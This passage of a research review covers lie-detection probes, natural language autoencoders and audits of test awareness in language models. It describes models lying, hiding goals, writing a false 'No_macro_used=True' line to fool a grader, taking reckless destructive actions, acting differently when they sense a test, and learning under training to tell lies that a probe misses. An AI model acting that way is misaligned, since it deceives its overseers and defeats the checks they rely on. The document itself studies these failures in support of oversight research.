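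Finally, nobody has a confirmed set of strategic lies that a frontier model told spontaneously. Even if a developer confirmed one such lie, there would still be no principled way to generalise from it to other kinds of deception or to the model's more capable successors.

### How scores change with size and capability

In *Caught in the Act*, an early study of model size, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models from the Qwen 2.5 family write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They trained a logistic regression probe on the last token of each argument to tell the two apart. Probe accuracy was near chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70% to 80% on models with 7 billion or more. They also report over 90% for reasoning versions, but only one model, DeepSeek 7B, reached that level. Accuracy on the other reasoning model, which had 1.5 billion parameters,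 stayed below 70%.

The researchers then removed the direction the probe had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in the two largest. Larger models may represent the difference in more ways, but their activations also have more dimensions, which gives a probe more directions to find.

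Cooney and colleagues tested the widest range of models, prompting 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to lie. For each of four detectors, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and the detector's balanced accuracy. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so 1 means that a more capable model always had the higher accuracy and 0 means no relationship. The correlations were between 0.41 and 0.71. Grouping their results by capability gives the following median balanced accuracies.

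| Capability score | Models | Probe with Goldowsky-Dill's design | Follow-up probe | Text judge that reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 16 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 19 to 39 | 11 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 42 to 54 | 11 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The medians rise steadily but predict individual results poorly. On Kimi K2.6, the most capable of the 31 models, the follow-up probe reached only 0.73, compared with 0.82 on Qwen3.5 4B. From Qwen3.5 27B to its successor, Qwen3.6 27B, the capability score rose from 42 to 46, while one probe fell from 0.95 to 0.84 and the other from 0.93 to 0.88. The 31 models also come from only nine developers, so they are not 31 independent pieces of evidence.

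All of these lies were prompted. The probes did much worse on lies that came from training, which Cooney and colleagues tested only on two closely related 27-billion-parameter models. It is not yet known whether detection of such lies also improves with model capability.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the same four probe designs on nine models from three families. When the probes monitored agents with hidden side tasks, every design did far worse on the smallest model of each family, and almost every design improved with model size. The researchers trained the probes on the same FIBS examples for all nine models, so different training data can't explain the trend. On the three largest models, scores were still rising when the researchers had used all 153,000 training examples, so studies that train on a few hundred may underestimate what a probe could do on a large model.

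### A case where larger models looked worse

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar compared probes on four sizes of Gemma 3. On ordinary text, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size, too close to perfect to show a trend. He then had the models write in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The average AUROC was 0.652 at 1 billion parameters, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion, which is no better than guessing.

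Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and that this removes the superficial differences a narrowly trained probe relies on. When he added four of the styles to the training data, the probe's AUROC on the other four was about 0.98 at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. He concludes that narrow training data, not model size itself, caused the collapse.

Kumar's results also point to the choice of layer. In the second experiment, the probes trained without any added styles already averaged 0.91 at 4 billion parameters and 0.92 at 27 billion on the same eight styles. Most of the collapse, and all of the larger model's disadvantage, had therefore disappeared before he added any styles. For the largest model, he attributes the difference from the first experiment to using layer 34 instead of layer 27. A developer who had used only layer 27 could have concluded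 that probes stop working on larger models.

Kumar also trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on another, and concluded that the kinds become more distinct as models grow. A probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.85 on lies from the MASK benchmark at 4 billion parameters but 0.22 at 27 billion. The average AUROC over all six combinations was 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest. This is weak evidence for a trend because the average falls only in the largest model, but probes transferred poorly on average at every size.

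### The negative result on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Evidence from closed models is less encouraging. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried linear probes for truth on two of the five settings in their comparison at Anthropic: MASK and a model organism based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they asked about a hidden goal. They stopped work on probes because the first results were poor. Cooney and colleagues cite the Haiku result as a sign that probes might fail on particular models or on more capable ones, which was one of their reasons for testing so many models.

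The Haiku result is difficult to interpret. Researchers had trained the organism to exploit biases in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Wang and colleagues were unsure how well the organism understood its own goal, and detection scores were much lower in this setting than in the others. If the organism did not know about the goal, its denials were not lies. The poor result on MASK is harder to attribute to the test. Wang and colleagues included MASK as an easy case, and a Claude model prompted to look for false statements had an AUROC of 0.95 on it, so the lies were detectable without a probe.

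The result also does not show that Haiku's activations lacked the relevant information. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in Haiku that represented the correct option on their version of the Harm Pressure questions, and a detector built on this feature made no errors. The detector worked because it was specific to multiple-choice questions, whereas their truth probes had to work across settings without labelled examples from any of them. They warn that techniques they dropped early might do better with more development, and note that probes have already been useful in audits of frontier models.

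We can't tell from a single closed model whether its capability, its training or the probe caused the failure. But the failure shows that a rising trend among open models doesn't guarantee success on the next model.

### Why scores might rise with capability

Probes may score higher on larger models because those models represent falsehood more clearly. Larger models may also follow an instruction to lie more consistently, or know more of the answers. Either of these would raise a probe's score without making a lie any clearer in the activations.

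We can estimate the effect of instruction-following for Boxo and colleagues' models. An evaluator classified 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Suppose these are the shares of supposed lies that really were deceptive, and that half of all arguments were labelled deceptive and the other half were honest. A perfect detector would then agree with 83% of the labels on the small model and 90% on the large one. This difference of about 6 points is much smaller than the observed gap of at least 20 points. The real effect may be smaller still, because Boxo and colleagues also filtered out some arguments that didn't follow the instructions.

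Differences in knowledge could explain more of it. A small model that doesn't know the right answer can't know that it is arguing for a wrong one. Boxo and colleagues selected questions by how much factual recall they needed and how persuasive the wrong options could be, not by whether each model knew the answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. As models grow, more of their false statements are probably lies rather than mistakes, which would make the labels on a test set more accurate even if nothing else changed.

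Cooney and colleagues largely remove this problem by keeping only questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The upward trend remains, so differences in knowledge can't fully explain it. But a model that answers correctly under a neutral prompt may not lie when told to, so differences in how often models follow that instruction could still contribute.

The text judge in the table above, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the output of all 31 models without access to their activations, and its accuracy also rose with the models' capability. This is partly because some of the weakest models, including Llama 3.3 70B, write no reasoning for it to read. Since the judge was the same for every model, its improvement must come from what the models wrote or from more accurate labels, and the same causes may have helped the probes.

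Larger models are also better at recognising lies in text when prompted to do so, although the trend is not perfectly regular. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) prompted models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Qwen3 235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, Gemma 3 27B had 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance.

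Kumar's near-perfect scores on ordinary text don't help decide between the explanations. In 29% to 41% of his supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes scored these examples the same as successful lies in both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models. Kumar thinks the probes probably detect the deceptive prompt, although they would give the same scores if they detected an intention to deceive.

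Hollinsworth and colleagues' test with hints best separates the explanations. It controls for knowledge by using only questions that the model answers consistently. The honest and dishonest answers also come from the same hinted prompt, so the probe can't succeed by detecting an instruction that appears only with the lies. Detection was weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters per token, and the axial probe scored close to perfect on every Qwen model with at least 9 billion parameters.

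This is reasonable evidence that the difference between honest and dishonest answers becomes clearer as small models grow. But the probe used activations from the reply to a follow-up question, so the trend may also reflect that larger models may be better at answering that question. The probabilities the models assigned to "Yes" and "No" also gave nearly perfect detection on the Qwen models from 9 billion parameters up, and the probe had a clear advantage only on some of the smaller or weaker models. Because scores were already near the maximum at 9 billion parameters, the test can't show whether detection would improve or decline between a large open model and a frontier model.

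### Which lessons carry over

Small-model findings about how to design a test are more likely to apply to a frontier model than findings about the numbers inside a particular model.

| Lesson | Evidence from several models | At the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A probe may detect the instruction to lie | Kumar's probes scored instructed lies and instructed but correct answers alike at 4 and 27 billion parameters | Check for the same shortcut |
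| A label needs separate evidence of what the model believes | GPT-5 changed about 25% of Hopkins and colleagues' first labels, which came from many models | Use the same label designs |
| A probe needs simple baselines | The model's own "Yes" or "No" matched the best probes from 9 billion parameters up | Use the same baselines, with a stronger text monitor |
| Which layer is best | 31%, 97%, 48% and 44% of the way through Gemma 3, from smallest to largest | Measure again |
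| Threshold and error rates | One probe design had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.95 across models | Measure again |
| Which training data is best | More varied data raised the score from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6 27B and lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5 27B | Measure again |
| Which probe design is best | Four designs did about equally well on most large models, but on Kimi K3 the scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 | Measure again |

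A developer can't copy a probe directly from one model to another, because the probe's weights have to match the length of the model's activations, which is 1,152 numbers in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 5,376 in the largest. A recipe for training the probe may not work on another model either. More varied training data helped on one Qwen model but hurt on its immediate predecessor.

Failures on small models are generally more useful to a frontier developer than successes. If a probe on a small model succeeds by detecting an instruction to lie, the dataset allows that shortcut, and a larger model probably represents the instruction at least as clearly. A shortcut that doesn't appear on a small model may still appear on a larger one. For example, a small model may write in a robotic style too poorly to test how the probe handles that style.

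Probes for frontier models probably also need to be tested on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise lies from the text. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Adding more kinds of lies to the training data didn't improve the results on new kinds. These detectors were not activation probes, but Kumar's probes failed in much the same way.

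### Large open-weight models as an intermediate test

Before relying on a result from small models, a developer or outside researcher can check whether it holds in the largest open-weight models. These models can work as agents over many steps and reason at length, and researchers can read their activations. Some may also recognise when they are being tested. Cooney and colleagues cite a report of an open-weight model that behaves strategically in tests of its alignment.

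The results on Kimi K3 show why this is worth the effort. Of the four designs Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.89 when monitoring agents on that model, while the two that read many tokens reached 0.98. The four did about equally well on most other large models, and from those results a developer could reasonably have chosen the linear probe for its simplicity.

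Large open models also produce some falsehoods that no safety researcher planted. Casademunt, Cywiński, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, whose training leads them to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested all four probe designs on six models using 90 such questions, and each design had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

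These lies are more natural than most test cases, but they are a limited substitute for strategic deception because the model may be repeating an official position without any aim of its own. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that a judge scored as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes the two groups easier to separate. A monitor from another country can often use historical knowledge to spot the falsehood, so a probe could succeed here and still miss a lie about the model's own goals. Larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer of these falsehoods, so test cases may become harder to collect as models improve.

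### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's activations, so they depend on what its developer discloses. Cooney and colleagues sketch how a developer could support the high-confidence claims that the strong hope requires. The argument combines a detector's miss rate, measured on lies that a separate team has built to be hard to catch, with assumptions about why that rate would hold in deployment. For outsiders to check the argument, the developer would need to publish at least the following:

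1. The exact model version, the property that the probe is meant to detect, and the evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said in each kind of test case.
2. The probe's design, training data, layer and tokens, and how the developer chose them.
3. The threshold, the data used to set it, and the counts of detected lies, missed lies and false alarms at that threshold, along with the number of independent prompts or sessions.
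4. Scores for the same cases from a strong text monitor and from simply asking the model.
5. How often the model appeared to recognise the test, and whether the probe's recall was different in those cases.
6. The alarm rate on ordinary traffic, including long agent sessions.
7. Whether anyone used the probe's scores to train or select the model, since the model may then have learned to evade that particular probe.

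Even this would require trusting the developer, who could omit unfavourable tests. A blind test would be stronger, and outsiders could run it without access to the weights. They would write the test cases and keep the labels secret, and the developer would run the cases and return the probe's score for each one. The developer would have to fix the probe and the threshold beforehand, for the same reason that it shouldn't choose a layer using the final test set.

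A blind test works best when outsiders can determine the labels without access to the activations, for instance by questioning the model neutrally. To test for hidden goals, the developer would also have to provide model organisms based on the closed model or let outsiders fine-tune their own. Without these, outsiders could check whether the probe detects ordinary lies, but not whether it detects the model lying about itself.

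## How developers check for unspoken reasoning in frontier models

In its system cards, Anthropic publishes some findings from the activations of its closed models. These findings come from audits before release, which cover far fewer transcripts than the probes that OpenAI and Google run on live traffic. Those probes score every exchange for a property the developer chose in advance, whereas auditors often don't know what to look for. They may have only a strange transcript in which neither the answer nor the chain of thought explains what the model did.

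### Monitoring and suppressing internal features

In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave the model a search tool, told it that the user would not see the results, and planted fake results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. According to the blog dave-engineer.pages.dev (2025), the model sometimes lied by omission, and Anthropic considered this its most concerning example of deception-related behaviour during training.

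Leaving out the scandal is misleading, but it isn't a knowing falsehood. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the company followed up by monitoring internal features, the components into which a sparse autoencoder splits an activation. The card also describes the model internally conflating role-play with deception, which makes monitoring harder because a feature that is active in both cases can't show whether the model is deceiving its user or voicing a lying character.

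A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test, so Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.6 while suppressing its internal representations of being tested (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. The difference between the two at each layer gave a direction, which they subtracted from the activations while the model worked through a test. At the strongest setting, the change was about a tenth as large as a typical activation.

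If the model behaves worse with the direction suppressed, some of its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. But any large enough change to the activations can disturb a model, so researchers also need to subtract a random direction of the same size for comparison. Unchanged behaviour is also hard to interpret, because there may have been little test awareness to suppress. In six of nine alignment tests from the Opus 4.6 audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found almost no sign of it even without suppression. In the other three, stronger suppression steadily reduced both the spoken and the unspoken signs.

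### How a natural language autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of active features, and someone has to work out what each feature means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in sentences.

It has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor reads only this explanation and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the original and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

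‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between them. The verbaliser can lower this error only by writing something that tells the reconstructor what the activation contains.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads text cut off at a random point and lists what a language model would probably be processing there. The verbaliser learns to produce these lists from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own explanations, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor keeps training on the new explanations. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its starting point.

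The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that an activation is (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.3). The squared error is 0.25, compared with 1 for guessing the average, so if this case were typical the FVE would be 0.75. The autoencoders reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

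An explanation can therefore leave out something that accounts for only a small part of the activation with little penalty. An intention to deceive could be that small a part, so its absence from an explanation is weak evidence that the model has no such intention. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as a hidden trigger, even if other methods can detect it.

The training objective doesn't require the explanations to be readable or true, so the two parts could develop a private code. In early runs without the first stage, some explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor appears to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

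The method takes a lot of compute. The second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for Gemma 3 27B. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical. In an investigation like the one that followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an autoencoder might help where the written reasoning doesn't explain an action, but someone would have to pick those passages first.

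### When the explanations are wrong

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. In one example in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, and the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Further training did not make such errors less frequent.

Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use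 for judging individual claims.

Auditors at Anthropic therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and give little weight to details. This is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript, unlike claims about what the model was thinking. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer a likely motive from other information in the activation and report that motive as if the activation contained it. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the verbaliser could make the same wrong inference at each of them. A linear probe can also be wrong, but it has much less capacity to invent things.

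### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers a question from the researcher, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answer. For example, if the user asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, researchers can train the oracle to report that topic from activations later in the conversation. Anthropic used oracles and sparse autoencoder features in the Opus 4.6 audit.

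Querying an oracle is more convenient than using an NLA when an auditor has a specific question. But researchers rarely know the true answer for the states they care about most, so the oracle has to generalise from easier cases. The question also gives the oracle a hint. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a "yes" may be only a plausible guess. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian is better evidence, because no question suggested it.

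Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found both problems when they trained oracles on Opus 4.6. Simple changes in the wording of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. On a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently explained that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, an explanation unrelated to the request. The researchers trained these oracles on a single narrow set of questions and think this probably made both problems worse. The results therefore don't show how well a carefully trained oracle would do.

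They also tried starting the oracles from an NLA's verbaliser. This worked better than starting from the ordinary model, but so did a method that takes less compute, in which the model first learns to reproduce the preceding text from an activation. After very long training of this kind, some oracles tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question. An auditor who uses an oracle should also ask it about things that are certainly absent, to measure how often it wrongly says they are present.

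### Corroborating a finding without ground truth

An explanation of a model's reasoning is a hypothesis, so the auditor needs other evidence before acting on it. The Claude audits used four kinds of evidence, each of which can rule out a different mistake.

The simplest check is to change the prompt. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one transcript where it replied in Russian, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so that word was not the cause. Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and almost never mentioned others, so the verbaliser was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

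The pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are unusually good corroboration because anyone with access to the data can read them without relying on activations. Retraining the model without them would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour.

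Auditors can also use NLA explanations, a second internal method. In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and required it to use a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

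They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and the stored answer influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The verbaliser had therefore not invented the early calculation. The graph is less informative about intent, because sparse autoencoder features usually stand for broad concepts. They can confirm that an activation relates to deception, but they can rarely confirm a whole sentence about what the model is trying to do.

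A third approach is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA explanation at the end of the first line suggested that the model was planning to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words with "mouse" and its equivalents, reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" in roughly half the attempts. This shows that the direction affects the output, but adding a direction for "mouse" might make the word more likely even if the model had no plan.

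A second experiment avoids this objection. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but it always gave an odd number when the formula was removed. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at a single token of the system prompt and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction, and it always answered with a number. The comparison with a random direction rules out general disruption as the cause, and the edit did not mention odd numbers, so it could not simply have promoted the right word. However, whether the model gives an even number depends on small details of the prompt and the computation, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour on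 Anthropic's public service.

They borrowed this setup from Nitishinskaya and Schoen to study a behaviour that had appeared in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. During training, that model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The script doesn't show why the model added this false line. According to the NLA explanations, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it. If so, this was strategic deception and not just a knowing falsehood. The experiment with odd numbers supports the claim that a Claude model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but it can't confirm the motive in the macro case because the model and task were different.

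Finally, researchers can plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. The model had learned to exploit 47 of these biases while concealing that it did so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the documents claimed that reward models prefer this. An auditing agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, while agents with other interpretability tools but no NLA succeeded in less than 3%.

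Researchers who plant a fault know the right answer, so they can tell whether a method has found it or only produced a plausible story. Even with an NLA, the agents missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they did well by searching for "reward model", and an NLA did not help. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned both individual biases and reward models, but those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not mention reward models. Developers should also give auditors models without a planted fault, to check that the method doesn't report hidden motives where there are none.

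Wang and colleagues' truth probes failed on a Haiku model with the same kind of hidden goal, possibly because the model did not represent that goal internally. The NLA results suggest that a model trained this way does represent its behaviour as exploiting known biases, at least in some layers and contexts. This makes it somewhat more likely that the problem was with the probes or the choice of layer.

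### Spoken and unspoken awareness of tests

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript it never suggested in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA explanation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

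To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 explanations. They then compared how often transcripts were test-aware with how often the model mentioned a test in its own text.

| Transcripts from Opus 4.6 | Unspoken awareness, as measured by the NLA |
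|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The model never mentioned a test in the destructive coding transcripts. The NLA measure of test awareness exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Spoken awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. A developer who relied on the model's words would have concluded that it almost never recognised most of these tests.

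Because each transcript has 50 explanations, even a small error rate in the grader could produce many false alarms. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations, and its errors were independent, it would flag 78% of transcripts in which the model didn't suspect a test. It flagged under 1% of real conversations, so false alarms are much rarer in ordinary use. False alarms could be more common on benchmarks, because an explanation may describe a question as exam-like without the model suspecting a test. The researchers found this distinction the hardest part of designing the grader.

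They tested the measure in two further ways. First, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This could mean the model had become less suspicious, but the measure would also fall if the explanations had only been describing the exam format.

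Second, they steered the model towards and away from the direction that represents being tested, without changing the prompts. Measured awareness rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations they tried. So the verbaliser can detect this direction in an activation, and the prompt format can't explain the change. This doesn't prove that the unmodified model suspected it was being tested. The two tests support each other because the alternative explanation for one does not apply to the other.

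The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model is aware. In the blackmail test, for example, the NLA found less awareness than the model expressed in its own text. If the model's suspicion takes up 1% of a response, a sample of 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the stated suspicion often showed no sign of it.

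A developer could instead ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question can prompt the model to reconsider the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly. They acknowledge that a linear probe might also avoid both problems, and it would take far less compute to run.

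### Test awareness in newer Claude models

Later system cards use internal evidence to examine how test awareness affects a model's choices. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant test awareness and reasoning about being graded, which the model does not always verbalize. Anthropic also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its activations indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. This makes the actions less likely to be innocent mistakes.

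For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from its automated audits. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence of test awareness is weak or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that it is connected to a specific choice or action. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the share of transcripts that scored at least 6:

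| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures aren't comparable with the NLA percentages for Opus 4.6, which count any sign of awareness, whether or not it affected the model's behaviour. Mythos 5.2 may also have been aware of the test in some of the other 57% of transcripts, since some of those may have scored between 2 and 5.

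cheema's main criticism is that the card offers little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects someone to check, or take more risks because it expects no real consequences. The first would make the audit too optimistic and the second too pessimistic. Suppressing the internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, is one way to find out which it is, provided that the researchers report the behaviour with and without suppression for the same prompts.

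Activation evidence is only one part of Anthropic's overall judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the assessment at "low".

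### What outsiders can repeat

Outsiders can't repeat most of these audits, which require the model's activations and, for some checks, its training data. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access through an API. An API normally returns a model's text but not its activations. METR focused on whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, and its summary does not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

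Outsiders can test the method, however, because Anthropic has released the training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models. Researchers could apply these to models whose beliefs they have already checked, and count how often the explanations include a planted belief and how often they include one the model does not hold. This would give error rates for claims about a model's reasoning, which the published checks on claims about the input do not provide. The rates would still need to be measured separately on Claude, which only Anthropic or researchers it gives access to could do.

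## Using probe scores in training and re-testing after a model changes

A developer can use a working probe just to measure the model, or can also reward the model for low probe scores during training. Rewarding low scores might remove the unwanted behaviour, but it might also make the probe useless for measuring it.

### Why a falling score is ambiguous

If a deception probe's scores fall during training, the model may have stopped lying. It may instead have switched to kinds of lies the probe never detected, or training may have changed the activations so that the probe no longer detects lies it used to detect.

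Suppose 10% of a model's answers are lies and a probe catches 75% of them, so it flags 7.5% of answers, ignoring false alarms. After training, it flags 1%. The model may now lie in only 1.3% of its answers, with the probe still catching 75% of the lies. Or it may still lie in 10% of its answers, with the probe now catching only 10% of the lies. To tell which has happened, the developer needs lies that someone has confirmed without the probe.

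A probe can influence training even if its score is never part of the reward. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest probe score, that choice favours both honest versions and versions whose deception the probe misses. This pressure is probably much weaker than that from training directly on the score, which adjusts the model thousands of times.

### Training with a lie detector

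In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector helps decide which answers a model learns from. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a true and a false answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's instructions record that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The assistant admits this in the true answer and denies it in the false one.

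A logistic regression probe trained on 5% of the examples flagged suspected lies in the rest, and those flags influenced the labels. Simulated reviewers produced the labels, scoring an undetected lie 2 points, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Training therefore still favored a lie over a true answer whenever the probe missed the lie.

The outcome depended on the training method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from their rewards, so it can discover which lies succeed. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These are three of the models, most of which were versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

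| Training method | Detector's recall | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The share of lies rose above 85% with reinforcement learning once the detector's recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

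Under this points system, if the detector catches a share r of lies, a randomly chosen lie earns 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r points on average, which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if r is below one third. At 57% recall, random lies would earn about 0.3 points, less than the truth. Lying still earned more because the model learned to tell mostly lies that the detector missed. Average recall on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work in training.

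A third factor was how far training let the model move from its starting point. Reinforcement learning maximised

reward − β × D,

where D measures how much the model's outputs differ from those of the starting model, which was mostly honest. With a detector of about 70% recall, raising β brought the share of lies close to zero. With about 90% recall, β mattered much less.

These results come from one dataset and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave expect detectors to be more accurate on larger models, but they also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. They doubt that frontier developers can use a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, since recent training methods for reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties.

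The detector always used the original model's activations on the text, so training could change the score only by changing the answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when training can also change the activations that the probe reads.

### Training on a model's own activations
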